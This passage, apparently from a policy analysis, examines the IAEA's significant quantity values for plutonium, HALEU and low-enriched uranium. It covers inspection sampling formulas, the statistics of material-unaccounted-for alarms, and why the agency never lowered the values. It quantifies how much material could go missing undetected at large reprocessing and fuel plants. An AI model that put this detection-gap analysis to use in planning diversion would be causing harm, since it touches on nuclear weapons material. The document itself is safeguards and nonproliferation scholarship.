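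These rules still give some support to Cochran and Paine, who asked the IAEA to leave a margin for material taken from several places. American regulators leave such a margin, which is evidence that they consider it sensible when it is practical, but their rules do not establish how much plutonium a first bomb requires.

### The 75 kg value for low-enriched uranium

The 75 kg value for uranium below 20% would make sense if enrichment wasted two-thirds of the uranium-235, but it does not. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a smaller, richer product and a larger, poorer remainder called the tails. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the weight of the product is

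product = feed × (*f* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*),

where *f*, *p* and *t* are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the tails. Cochran's figure of about three SQs for uranium just under 20% comes from this kind of calculation. The table extends it to other material, with the same tails of 0.2–0.3% and the same product at 93.5%.

| One SQ of indirect-use uranium | Total weight | SQs of highly enriched uranium it could yield |
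|---|---|---|
| Just under 20% | About 375 kg | 3.0 |
| 5%, near the top of the range for present power reactors | 1,500 kg | 2.8–2.9 |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | 1.6–2.0 |

If an SQ is supposed to represent the material for one device, the value is therefore nearly three times too high for reactor fuel. To be consistent with the 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, it would have to be 25–27 kg of uranium-235 for enriched fuel and roughly 35–43 kg for natural uranium. These figures leave out losses in chemical processing, but a competent plant would not lose most of its uranium.

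The mismatch would grow if the IAEA accepted the proposed cut for direct-use material but left the value for low-enriched uranium unchanged. At 3 kg per SQ, one SQ of uranium enriched to just under 20% would yield almost 25 SQs of highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine's proposal did not address this problem.

Defending the 75 kg SQ because low-enriched uranium is further from a weapon counts the same consideration twice. A state that diverted the uranium would still have to enrich it, which takes time and a plant that the agency might discover. But the agency already accounts for this in its timeliness goal, which Cochran gives as one year for indirect-use material and one month for unirradiated direct-use material.

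The defence is also weaker for fuel near 20% than for natural uranium. Most enrichment work is done in the early stages, when a plant must remove a lot of uranium-238 for each kilogram of product. By the standard formula, with tails of 0.3%, uranium near 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 93.5%, and uranium at 5% has had about seven-tenths. Yet the IAEA counts a kilogram of uranium-235 in either material as the same fraction of an SQ.

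Enrichment technology did change after the UN experts made their estimates. American plants then used gaseous diffusion. Cochran quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, who explains that centrifuge plants need much less space and energy for the same output and are much harder to detect. A secret plant can also be significantly smaller if it starts with low-enriched instead of natural uranium. The assumption that low-enriched uranium is a long way from a weapon is therefore less sound now, and for a clearer technical reason than the assumption behind the plutonium value.

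Inspection methods have also improved. Miller says that sampling dust particles inside enrichment plants, introduced in 1995, has made it much easier to detect highly enriched uranium there. But such sampling does not reveal a secret plant at an unknown location, where a state would probably take diverted fuel.

### Uranium just under 20%

The most recent dispute is over the 20% enrichment line. Many designs for small or advanced reactors use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which usually means uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, though some people in the nuclear industry start the range at 5%. Today's light-water power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%. The IAEA classes all HALEU as indirect-use material because it is below the 20% line.

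Kemp, Lyman and colleagues challenged this in "The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" (*Science*, 2024). They argued that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20% enrichment, and that the rush towards HALEU, backed by billions of dollars from the American government, could undermine existing controls. Garwin, one of the five authors, had called for a lower plutonium value 30 years earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarised the claim more bluntly, saying that someone could make nuclear weapons from HALEU without enriching it further. Kemp and colleagues asked Congress to order a new review of the risks and suggested limiting reactor fuel to 10–12%.

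The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, replied that inspections, accounting and physical protection had prevented the diversion of HALEU. It also said that a material is not "weapons-usable" merely because it has a finite critical mass. Someone would still have to build a working device, which the society called "highly complex and even impossible for certain fuel types". It said in a press release that a unilateral American redefinition would be ill considered and would contradict a 2023 report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

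The first reply does not settle much, because good controls can prevent the diversion of material whether or not it is usable in a bomb. The second is more relevant, because a critical mass calculation leaves out most of the engineering, and a state would have more trouble with a fuel that is very hard to process than with plain uranium metal. But the IAEA's standard is whether it can exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive device. If the work is highly complex but impossible only for certain fuels, that possibility remains for the others.

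Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the *Science* article unconvincing in several respects. They would choose the maximum enrichment by weighing the risk of proliferation against the benefits of the technology, and they thought a lower limit would do real harm to civil nuclear power. That is a sensible way to decide which fuels governments should allow, but it is less useful for setting an SQ, which is meant to describe how much material could make a bomb, regardless of the reactor's benefits.

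The American government did not endorse either side. In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, published a reply by its head, Jill Hruby (NNSA, 2025). She was "finalizing plans" to commission a National Academies study of the risks, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. She said that the type of reactor and the enrichment, amount and form of the fuel all mattered. If so, a single line at 20% enrichment leaves out much of what determines the risk.

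Lyman, one of the five, wrote in a November 2025 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that a declassified cable reinforced the concerns about HALEU. His paper *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) also addresses the American rules against theft. Under those rules, Category I requires at least 20% enrichment, so no amount of HALEU currently falls into it.

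If the IAEA decided that uranium enriched to just below 20% was directly usable in weapons, it would still have to set a significant quantity for it. It could extend the 25 kg value to these lower enrichments, but that might be too strict, because uranium-235 is much less useful to a bomb-maker at low enrichment. Experts without access to secret weapons research cannot easily determine the right figure.

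The argument from further enrichment does not depend on whether Kemp and colleagues are right about using HALEU directly. Lyman notes that the new reactors would need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU. A small reactor with 300 kg of fuel enriched to 19.75% would hold about 59 kg of uranium-235, or 0.8 SQs at the present value. A state could divert all of this fuel without reaching one SQ, then enrich it further in a secret plant to produce about 2.3 SQs of highly enriched uranium.

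## What would a lower value change in inspections?

Halving the SQ for plutonium would make inspectors measure up to twice as many items in a store, but it would not by itself make them visit more often. It would matter more at bulk-handling facilities, where measurement errors already make a loss of 8 kg hard to detect. At the largest of these plants, a loss that size cannot be reliably detected from the annual accounts, so a lower SQ would make little difference unless operators also measured their plutonium more accurately or drew up their accounts more often.

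### Items that inspectors can count

The earlier example of 100 cans used exact arithmetic to work out how many items inspectors must check. For planning, the IAEA uses a simpler formula that gives almost the same answer:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*)).

Here *n* is the number of items to check, *N* is the number in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and *d* is the number of items that make up one SQ. Planners find *d* by dividing the SQ by the average content of an item and rounding up.

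If inspectors choose *n* of the *N* items at random, they miss any particular empty one with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that they miss all *d* empty items is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

Suppose a store has 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing a diversion of one SQ. If the SQ is 8 kg, or four cans, inspectors must check 438 cans. At 4 kg, or two cans, they must check 684, and at 2 kg, or one can, they must check 900. The sample is still 900 at 1 kg, because planners round half a can up to a whole one.

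So halving the SQ increases the sample size by 56% in this store, and Cochran and Paine's eightfold cut roughly doubles it. The increase depends on how much plutonium each item contains. The table gives the sample size for 1,000 items, again with a 10% chance of missing a diversion.

| Plutonium in each item | SQ of 8 kg | SQ of 4 kg | SQ of 2 kg | SQ of 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 29 | 56 | 109 | 206 |
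| 2 kg | 438 | 684 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 kg | 684 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

For small items, the sample nearly doubles each time the SQ is halved, but it is small to begin with. For large items, inspectors already have to check most of the store, so the sample can't grow as much.

The last row is close to the case of spent fuel. According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, an assembly from a light-water reactor normally contains at most half an SQ of plutonium. Inspectors who count these assemblies already aim to notice a single missing one, as they do at research reactors, so a lower SQ would not change the counting.

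The formula also gives the benefit of a lower SQ. If inspectors check 438 of the 1,000 cans, as they would at 8 kg, they already have about a 68% chance of detecting the loss of two cans, or 4 kg, and a 44% chance of detecting the loss of one. Adopting an SQ of 4 kg would improve the chance of detecting a two-can loss from 68% to 90%, but would require 246 more measurements.

All this assumes that inspectors recognise an emptied item when they measure it. If measurement error is too large to ignore, the agency divides the sample of items among methods of different accuracy. A lower SQ would probably require more measurements with the slower, more accurate methods. If the SQ were 1 kg, a can that should hold 2 kg of plutonium but is half full would be short by one SQ, so a quick check that it contains some plutonium would not be enough. Inspectors might have to take some of the material for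 chemical analysis, for example at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria.

### Material that inspectors have to measure

At bulk-handling facilities, inspectors rely on the operator's accounts, which they check with their own measurements. At the end of each material balance period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock.

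Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left, according to its records. If the operator measures 117 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

In a plant that handles only countable items, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a bulk plant, the IAEA expects the MUF to differ from zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Inspectors therefore ask whether the MUF is larger than measurement error could plausibly explain.

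To answer this, they combine the errors in all four terms into a standard deviation, σ, which describes the typical size of the error in the MUF. Repeating the measurements with the same equipment reduces the random part of this error but not the systematic part, such as the error from a badly calibrated scale.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives SAGSI's guidelines as a detection probability of at least 90–95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. These criteria determine the smallest loss the accounts can reliably reveal.

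Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing is missing. The MUF then exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so inspectors can set the alarm at that level. If the plant has really lost an amount *L*, the MUF will vary around *L* instead of zero. For it to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, *L* must be another 1.645σ higher:

*L* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

To detect a loss of 8 kg this reliably, a plant needs a σ of no more than 2.4 kg. The limit falls to 1.2 kg for a loss of 4 kg and to 0.3 kg for a loss of 1 kg.

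A plant that only just meets the goal at 8 kg has an alarm level of 4 kg. If the IAEA halved the SQ and left the alarm level where it was, inspectors would have a 50% chance of detecting a loss of 4 kg, the new SQ, and about an 11% chance of detecting a loss of 1 kg. They could raise the chance of detecting a 4 kg loss to 95% by lowering the alarm level to zero, but then half of all balances would set off an alarm when nothing was missing.

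This case was probably not unusual. The IAEA said in 1983 that nearly all the smaller plants handling plutonium or highly enriched uranium under its safeguards could detect the loss of one SQ through accounting, "although sometimes with difficulty". If the value had been lower, some of them could not have met the goal.

The acceptable rate of false alarms is partly a matter of judgement. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or even switch off the detection system. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, was more willing to accept them, pointing out that most people put up with more sensitive airport security checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That could justify a rate somewhat above 5%, but nobody would take an alarm seriously if it went off half the time. A false alarm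 at a plutonium plant can also stop production, whereas one at an airport usually delays people by a few minutes.

### Large reprocessing plants

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from it. In 1983 the IAEA acknowledged that measurement errors were generally around 1% of the material measured, and that 1% of a large bulk plant's throughput could be considerably more than one SQ. Most of the large plants handling direct-use material were then in nuclear-weapon states, and none was under safeguards.

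In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the smallest loss of plutonium that inspectors could reliably detect at Japan's Rokkasho plant, which has a capacity of 800 t of spent fuel a year. As Lyman reports, Miller assumed a measurement error of 1% and one full stocktaking a year. The result was 246 kg, or more than 30 SQs.

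By the calculation above, Miller's result implies a throughput of just under 7.5 t of plutonium a year. One per cent of this gives a σ of just under 75 kg, and 3.29σ is 246 kg.

Lyman describes 246 kg as the loss needed for 95% certainty that someone had diverted plutonium and that the shortfall was not just measurement error. This is a little too pessimistic, because the alarm would go off at a measured shortfall of about 123 kg. A true loss of 246 kg would set it off 95% of the time.

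The correction does little to help detect a loss of one SQ. With a σ of 75 kg, an annual balance has about a 6% chance of setting off the alarm if 8 kg is missing, between 5% and 6% if 4 kg is missing, and 5% if nothing is missing. The IAEA could therefore halve the SQ for such a plant without changing what inspectors can detect from its annual accounts.

Miller thought the agency should treat its detection goals as a test of whether safeguards work. Instead, it had adopted a looser standard for accounting, based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. According to Lyman, the agency had apparently dropped this standard by 1991. Dropping it did not reduce the measurement error. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as an attempt to make accounting stricter, and suggests that it could also have been a way to hide how poor the results were, but he gives no evidence of the agency's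 motive.

### Drawing up the accounts more often

One remedy Miller proposed was to close the balance more often. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a week than in a year, so a 1% error amounts to fewer kilograms. The table gives the most plutonium that can pass through in one balance period while a 1% error still allows reliable detection of one SQ. The last column applies this to a plant that processes 7.5 t a year at a steady rate.

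| SQ | Most plutonium per balance period | Time between balances |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 243 kg | 12 days |
| 4 kg | 122 kg | 6 days |
| 1 kg | 30 kg | 1.5 days |

With weekly balances, the smallest loss this plant could reliably detect would be about 4.7 kg. This agrees with Miller's finding that weekly balances would be enough to detect a sudden loss of 8 kg. They would not be quite enough to reliably detect a loss of 4 kg.

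Even weekly balances are hard to achieve. A full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, according to Lyman and to Kuperman and colleagues, because the operator has to clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve any anomalies. The IAEA wrote in 1983 that a plant could shut down for this at most four times a year, and that most operators would accept only one or two.

The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments measure the plutonium while it is inside the running plant. These measurements have errors of their own, and measuring more often doesn't reduce the amount of plutonium in the tanks and pipes. The times in the table leave this out, so they are too generous.

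More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each weekly balance, a plant would have two or three a year. To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% for the whole year, inspectors would have to raise the weekly alarm level from 1.645σ to about 3.1σ. The smallest loss they could detect with 95% probability would then be about 6.8 kg, which is still below the present SQ but well above 4 kg.

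Besides checking the accounts, the IAEA seals material that is not in use, puts cameras where material should not move, and keeps inspectors continuously present at some larger plants. A lower SQ would add little to the cost of these measures, because a seal costs the same whether the SQ is 8 kg or 1 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues argue that seals and cameras cannot replace better accounting, since a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, pumps, valves and tanks to cover completely.

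### Have measurements improved?

Lyman concluded, as did Kuperman and colleagues, that measurements at reprocessing plants had hardly improved since 1990. Both cited the IAEA's expected error for a plutonium balance at these plants, which was still 1% in 2001. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 1% for reprocessing plants, and it gives 0.5% for plants that make plutonium fuel.

However, this is poor evidence of how accurate the instruments are. The agency set these figures in the 1970s, and the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) acknowledges that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago and that nobody has revised them. They would still be 1% and 0.5% even if measurements had become much more accurate.

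The agency revises its targets for single measurements, such as weighing a container or finding the concentration of plutonium in a sample. It published the first international set in 1993 and revised it in 2000, 2010 and 2022. Its analysts start with a database of more than 30 years of measurements in which inspectors and operators measured the same material, and outside experts then review the results. Each edition refers to a particular year because the agency expects instruments and methods to change, an approach it has never taken with the SQ.

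The error for a whole plant also depends on how much material is at each stage and in what form, so these targets alone are not enough to calculate it. Scrap and waste are especially hard to measure. The glossary's expected errors, also from the 1970s, are 4% for separate stores of scrap and 25% for waste. Someone outside the agency would need a plant's own error estimates to calculate its present σ.

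For the largest plants, the conclusion probably does not depend on the exact figure. Detecting a loss of 8 kg in an annual balance of 7.5 t would require an overall error of about 0.03%, a thirtieth of the 1% that Miller assumed. Even if measurements had improved tenfold, the smallest detectable loss would still be about 25 kg, which is three significant quantities at the present value of 8 kg and six at 4 kg.

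Better measurements could make more difference at small plants. If a plant only just met the 8 kg goal in 1983 and has since halved its measurement error, it can now meet a 4 kg goal with the same number of stocktakings.

Low-enriched uranium has a similar problem. A hypothetical fuel plant that processes 500 t of uranium a year at 4% enrichment would handle 20 t of uranium-235. The agency's expected error for uranium fuel fabrication is 0.3%, which gives a σ of 60 kg and a smallest detectable loss of 197 kg. That is 2.6 SQs at the present value of 75 kg. If the agency cut the value to 25 kg, to match highly enriched uranium, the same loss would be nearly eight SQs. So although the present value is the hardest to defend, lowering it much would make the agency miss its goal by a wider margin at plants like this.

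### Plutonium left in the equipment

Some of the plutonium that goes into a plant sticks to the equipment or collects in cracks and corners. Cochran and Paine use a simplified example to explain why this matters for the choice of SQ. In their example, a plant makes reactor fuel from about 700 kg of plutonium a year, and about 15 kg of that stays behind in its sealed production lines. The operators can measure this residue only from outside, to an accuracy of perhaps 10%.

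The uncertainty is 1.5 kg after the first year. After five years, 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, nearly one SQ at the present value. Cochran and Paine argue that only then would the IAEA become seriously concerned. With an SQ of 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed that amount within the first year, and the agency would have to ask the operator to shut down the plant and clean it out.

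They compare the uncertainty directly with the SQ, which is less strict than requiring a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms. If their 10% is one standard deviation, inspectors lose the ability to reliably detect one SQ missing from the plant much sooner than this comparison suggests.

| SQ | Uncertainty equals one SQ after | Reliable detection of one SQ ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 5 years 4 months | 19 months |
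| 4 kg | 2 years 8 months | 10 months |
| 1 kg | 8 months | 2 months |

So even the present SQ would justify a clean-out in the second year, if the agency applied SAGSI's guidelines strictly. The long wait before anyone acts is part of the problem in the example, and the agency could shorten it without changing the SQ.

The example also assumes that each year's error adds fully to the last. That is reasonable if the same instrument always reads too high or too low. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would partly cancel, and the uncertainty after five years would be about 3.4 kg instead of 7.5 kg. Cochran and Paine point out that the real uncertainty could also be larger, because they left out the errors in measuring what enters and leaves the plant.

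A lower SQ would help here by forcing the operator to find the missing material before much had built up, but it would not give the agency the warning within weeks that it wants for separated plutonium. With an SQ of 1 kg, the operator would still have months between clean-outs and would lose production at each one. Equipment that retained less plutonium would be a better solution, but this is easier to arrange before a plant is built.

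### Would inspections have to be twice as frequent?

Moore says that if the IAEA cut the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, with a "huge impact" on the cost of safeguards. That estimate is fair for some bulk plants but too high for most stores of countable items.

He reasons that inspectors must come often enough to prevent a state from diverting one SQ between visits. This makes sense if the plutonium available grows steadily. A plant that separates 4 kg a month takes two months to produce one SQ at the present value of 8 kg, and would take one month if the value were lowered to 4 kg.

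For a store that holds hundreds of kilograms from the start, the agency decides how often to inspect based on its timeliness goal, which depends on the form of the material and not on the SQ. If inspectors must check a store of plutonium oxide once a month when the SQ is 8 kg, they would have to check it just as often if the SQ were 4 kg.

Inspectors would have more to do on each visit. In the store of 2 kg cans, they would measure 56% more cans. If measuring cans took up half of a visit (an invented share), and travel, paperwork and checking seals took up the rest, the visit would be 28% longer. Even if the significant quantity were lowered to 1 kg, the visit would be only about 53% longer, as long as inspectors could use the same instruments.

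Halving the SQ comes closer to doubling the work where the agency relies on the MUF. Cochran and Paine's fuel plant, with 700 kg of plutonium a year and the agency's expected error of 0.5%, would need at least two balances a year to detect one SQ reliably at 8 kg, three at 4 kg and twelve at 1 kg. Without rounding to whole balances, halving the SQ exactly doubles the number. Three stocktakings a year may be feasible, though operators would resist them. Twelve would be far more than the four the agency considered possible in 1983.

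Moore's estimate could be too low for small stocks. A laboratory with 5 kg of plutonium has less than one SQ at the present value of 8 kg, but would have more than one if the value were 4 kg. Cochran and Paine expected that inspectors would have to visit such places more often, since a state could combine several small stocks. Moving a laboratory from yearly to monthly inspections would mean twelve times as many visits. The number of additional inspections under a lower SQ therefore depends partly on how many places hold between 4 and 8 kg, a question Moore does not discuss.

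The agency could also lower the SQ without paying for more inspections, by accepting a smaller chance of detection. In the store of 1,000 cans, it could keep checking 438 and change its goal from a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg to a 68% chance of detecting the loss of 4 kg. The new goal would be closer to what a capable state needs for a bomb, but the inspection would be the same, so nobody would be safer unless the agency then used the new goal to argue for more inspectors or better instruments.

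## Why were the values never lowered?

The IAEA has not given a full public explanation. In 1994 its officials cited the cost of inspections and the wishes of member states, and said earlier reviews had not found enough reason for a change. A study the agency finished a few months later found that some of its planning values might be out of date, but the agency did not propose new ones. It concentrated instead on detecting secret nuclear activities, which had become the more urgent problem after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme. A tight budget is the best-documented reason for keeping the values, and most of the other explanations rest on inference.

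### The agency's answers to its critics

Cochran and Paine reprinted the agency's two responses to their August 1994 request. The first came from David Kyd, the spokesman who acknowledged that the agency had long known its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, adding that they set the benchmarks. He said the 121 members preferred the higher values partly because lower ones would make inspections much more expensive. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. Kyd estimated this could easily double if the agency had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels.

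The figures came from SAGSI, so member states chose them less directly than Kyd implied, but those states do control the agency's budget.

Bruno Pellaud, the Deputy Director General for safeguards, sent the second response on 13 September. He did not repeat Kyd's admission, but wrote that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old and that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly. Each time, it had considered the mass of material, its isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found "not sufficient justification to change SQ values".

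Pellaud did not say how much weight each factor carried, which matters because the cost of inspections has no effect on how much plutonium a bomb needs. If the reviews found that 8 kg was technically right, cost was irrelevant. If they found that it was too high but that a lower figure would be too expensive, the agency was letting its budget set what it defined as a technical quantity. Kyd's admission suggests the second, but outsiders cannot check because Pellaud gave no dates or titles for the reviews.

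Shea's *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* gave a clearer technical argument in 1999, when he was a senior official in the safeguards department. He wrote that the agency considered 8 kg of plutonium adequate for a state's first weapon, allowing for processing losses and the need to design conservatively without nuclear tests. A designer who cannot test a bomb might well use extra material to be more confident that it will work. The Nagasaki bomb used only 6.1 kg, but the United States had tested the design three weeks earlier.

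This is probably the best technical defence of 8 kg, but it doesn't fit the agency's definition very well. A cautious designer needs more material than the smallest amount with which a less cautious one might succeed. A government in a hurry could accept a weaker bomb or a higher risk of failure, and the definition requires the agency to rule out that possibility before it treats a smaller amount as insufficient.

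### The study of 1994–95

Pellaud promised that the agency would present proposals for a stronger safeguards system to its Board in March 1995, and said it was studying changes to the SQ and similar values as part of this. The study was already under way by 29 August 1994, when the agency told its members in a progress report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System*, that it was considering the technical case for changing the plutonium SQ. The report did not mention a similar review for highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine had sent their letter only 11 days before the report, so the agency had probably started this work independently of them.

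The work was part of Programme 93+2, which the agency launched in December 1993 to design a more effective and economical safeguards system within two years. One task was to estimate how the cost of safeguards depended on the SQ, the timeliness goals and the probability of detection, and the staff had chosen a range of values to test for each.

Kyd's estimate that costs could double was probably an informed guess. Six days after his remarks appeared, the agency wrote in the progress report that the sensitivity of costs to these values was "not sufficiently well known". It could easily estimate the cost of an additional visit to a plant, but changing the SQ would alter the number of measurements within a visit, and the cost of each measurement varied from plant to plant.

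IAEA staff told the Board on 21 February 1995 that some of the values SAGSI had recommended in the 1970s "may have been overtaken by progress in nuclear technology" (reproduced in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System*, 1995). They did not say which ones, and they were referring to conversion and detection times as well as quantities of material, so they were not quite conceding that 8 kg was too high. SAGSI had told the agency in November 1994 that it was interested in re-examining the values. The staff added that they would have to consider any update together with the rest of the reforms.

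They gave estimates for several possible changes, but not for a lower SQ.

| Possible change | Effect on the IAEA's yearly costs |
|---|---|
| Environmental sampling, with 1,000 samples a year | About $5.2 million more |
| Better analysis of information about states | About $0.3 million more |
| Full safeguards at 20–25 more uranium conversion plants | Up to $1.7 million more |
| Remote monitoring at 79 facilities | $1.3 million less, after spending $6.25 million on equipment and installation |
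| Doubling the timeliness goal for spent fuel | About $3 million less |
| Lowering the SQ | No estimate |

According to the staff, changes in detection times and in the number of interim inspections (visits between annual stocktakings) affected cost by far the most. This is hard to reconcile with Kyd's claim, because a change that doubled a $68 million budget would surely have been among the most expensive. But the paper does not give the range of SQs that the staff tested, which may not have gone as low as 1 kg.

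The agency studied the question but did not reach a public decision. The staff included adjustments to the SQ in their overview of possible reforms but left them out of the action they recommended to the Board. They put the detailed analyses in background documents, which member states could request. There seems to be no public account of whether SAGSI later re-examined the SQ or what it concluded.

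### A flat budget

Shea reported in 1999 that the agency's budget had not grown for more than ten years, even though it had taken on new inspections in South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and the former Soviet republics. Inspections in nuclear-weapon states, which the agency is allowed but not obliged to carry out, were among the first things cut back when money was short. The agency had 220 inspectors, only 20 more than the number Kyd had given five years earlier.

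The members were reluctant to pay more. When the Board discussed the reforms in March 1995, Pakistan's governor said that lower costs, or at least no increase, should be a major criterion for judging them, and perhaps the main one. Poland's governor wanted to keep the safeguards budget to a minimum, and Cuba's did not want any increase to affect spending on the agency's other main activities. They were discussing the reforms as a whole, but the same objections would have applied to a lower SQ.

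The agency's later changes to the timeliness goals also support the budget explanation. It examined both the SQ and the timeliness goals in 1995. It later relaxed the goals for some states, which reduces the number of inspections, but it did not lower the SQ, a change that would have meant more work. Money was probably not the only consideration, because greater confidence that a state has no secret reprocessing plant is a sound technical reason to check its spent fuel less often.

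The IAEA is still short of money. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) says that the effort the agency needs to meet its legal obligations "continues to increase". Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded and thinks this makes any change to the SQ "politically charged".

However, a tight budget explains the limited number of inspections better than it explains the unchanged SQ. The agency could have lowered the SQ at no extra cost by accepting a smaller chance of detection, such as 68% instead of 90% in the earlier example of 1,000 cans. An agency whose main job is to provide reassurance would probably be reluctant to publish a lower chance of detection, though no document shows that this influenced its decision.

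### Plutonium plants and their owners

Cochran and Paine wrote that defenders of the existing values also pointed to plants that could not meet even the current standards, but did not name those defenders. The argument is plausible, because a loss of 8 kg is hard to detect at a large bulk-handling facility. Shea explained that the detection goals stay fixed as plants get bigger, so inspectors must look for a smaller share of the material, and safeguards become more extensive and intrusive. At the most demanding reprocessing plants, this could mean continuous inspection, on-site laboratories and tens of millions of dollars of equipment.

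A lower SQ would have increased this pressure, but no plant would have had to close. The agency could have made exceptions for large plutonium plants, as it had for a few plants handling low-enriched uranium. That would have been embarrassing, because the agency would in effect have been admitting that someone could remove enough plutonium for several bombs without it reliably showing up in the accounts, a gap that looked smaller with the SQ kept at 8 kg.

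The nuclear industry openly opposed the change. Marilyn Meigs, a senior official at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told *The New York Times* that the real aim of Cochran and Paine's proposal was "to shut down the reprocessing industry". She said companies would have to refit all their facilities to measure smaller quantities at any place and time, which would be so expensive that nobody would do it. She also said that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site, and that the priority should be to get "renegade" nations to accept the existing safeguards.

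Meigs was partly right about the motive. Cochran told the newspaper that the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce, and that good safeguards were the second-best option. But she exaggerated the costs. A lower SQ would not require new instruments everywhere, since inspectors could still count spent fuel assemblies and check seals as before. It would also affect her company's British plants less than she implied because, as Shea noted, the IAEA had only enough money to apply safeguards in Britain in limited situations.

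Her comments show that at least one company would have resisted a lower SQ, but not that the company influenced the agency. If industry did influence the agency, it probably did so through governments. Japan, Russia and several European countries had invested heavily in plutonium fuel, and members of the Board would have had to accept many of the additional inspections at their own plants. In the March 1995 debate, Japan's governor said that making safeguards more efficient was just as important as strengthening them.

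Countries with plutonium industries sometimes accepted inconvenient measures. Japan and Britain let the agency test environmental sampling at reprocessing plants in 1994. Switzerland's governor welcomed the staff's willingness to consider updating the planning values, although he did not ask for a lower SQ. Brazil, which had no comparable plutonium industry, raised some of the strongest objections to the reforms. Its governor argued that they went beyond existing agreements and questioned why nuclear-weapon states should be exempt from some of the new reporting.

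### Secrecy

*The New York Times* also reported weapons experts' view that disinformation had probably skewed the rules, because governments wanted to convince aspiring nuclear states and terrorists that bombs were hard to build. The experts also suspected that governments had wanted controls loose enough for the nuclear industry to grow. The newspaper did not name these experts or cite any documents.

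The history of the 8 kg figure gives this theory little support. The figure came from a Swedish study for a UN cost estimate, and there is no sign that the Swedes meant to mislead anyone. Secrecy more plausibly explains why nobody corrected the figure over the next two decades. American and Soviet officials knew more than most people about the minimum amounts, but they could not easily explain to an international committee why 8 kg was too high without revealing how their own weapons worked.

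By 1994 secrecy was no longer a good reason to keep the plutonium value at 8 kg. The American government allowed its experts to acknowledge publicly that 4 kg could be enough for a weapon, so the IAEA could have adopted that figure without revealing anything secret. Secrecy would have been a more serious obstacle to setting a value below 4 kg, or to lowering the value for highly enriched uranium, for which there was no comparable official figure.

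### The better use of an inspector's time

The agency's most persuasive defence is that it had more important things to fix. Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been running a large secret weapons programme. The programme began at the Tuwaitha research centre, where the agency was already inspecting some buildings, and later expanded to other sites. Routine inspections covered declared material at agreed points within a plant. With a lower SQ, inspectors would have checked that material more thoroughly, but they still would not have entered the other buildings.

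The agency could do much more about this problem by spending the same money on environmental sampling, which tests for traces of nuclear material that escape from a plant. Field trials showed that sampling was very effective at revealing undeclared work at or near nuclear sites. If Kyd was right about the cost of lower values, the extra $68 million a year would have paid for 13 sampling programmes of the size the agency proposed.

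A lower SQ would also have increased routine work on declared material, which the agency was trying to reduce to pay for its reforms. In 1993 it spent about $7 million, or more than $16 million with overheads, on interim inspections to check irradiated material at power reactors. The staff expected to save some of this money through remote monitoring and closer cooperation with national inspectors, and to spend it on new measures.

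Pellaud also wrote in his letter that the probability of detection is a continuum, so inspectors have some chance of noticing the loss of any amount of material. A state that takes 7 kg of plutonium does not escape detection simply because one SQ is 8 kg. He is right, so an SQ somewhat above the true value does less damage than it might seem. The argument is weaker for large reprocessing plants, where inspectors have little chance of noticing a loss of either 4 or 8 kg from the annual accounts.

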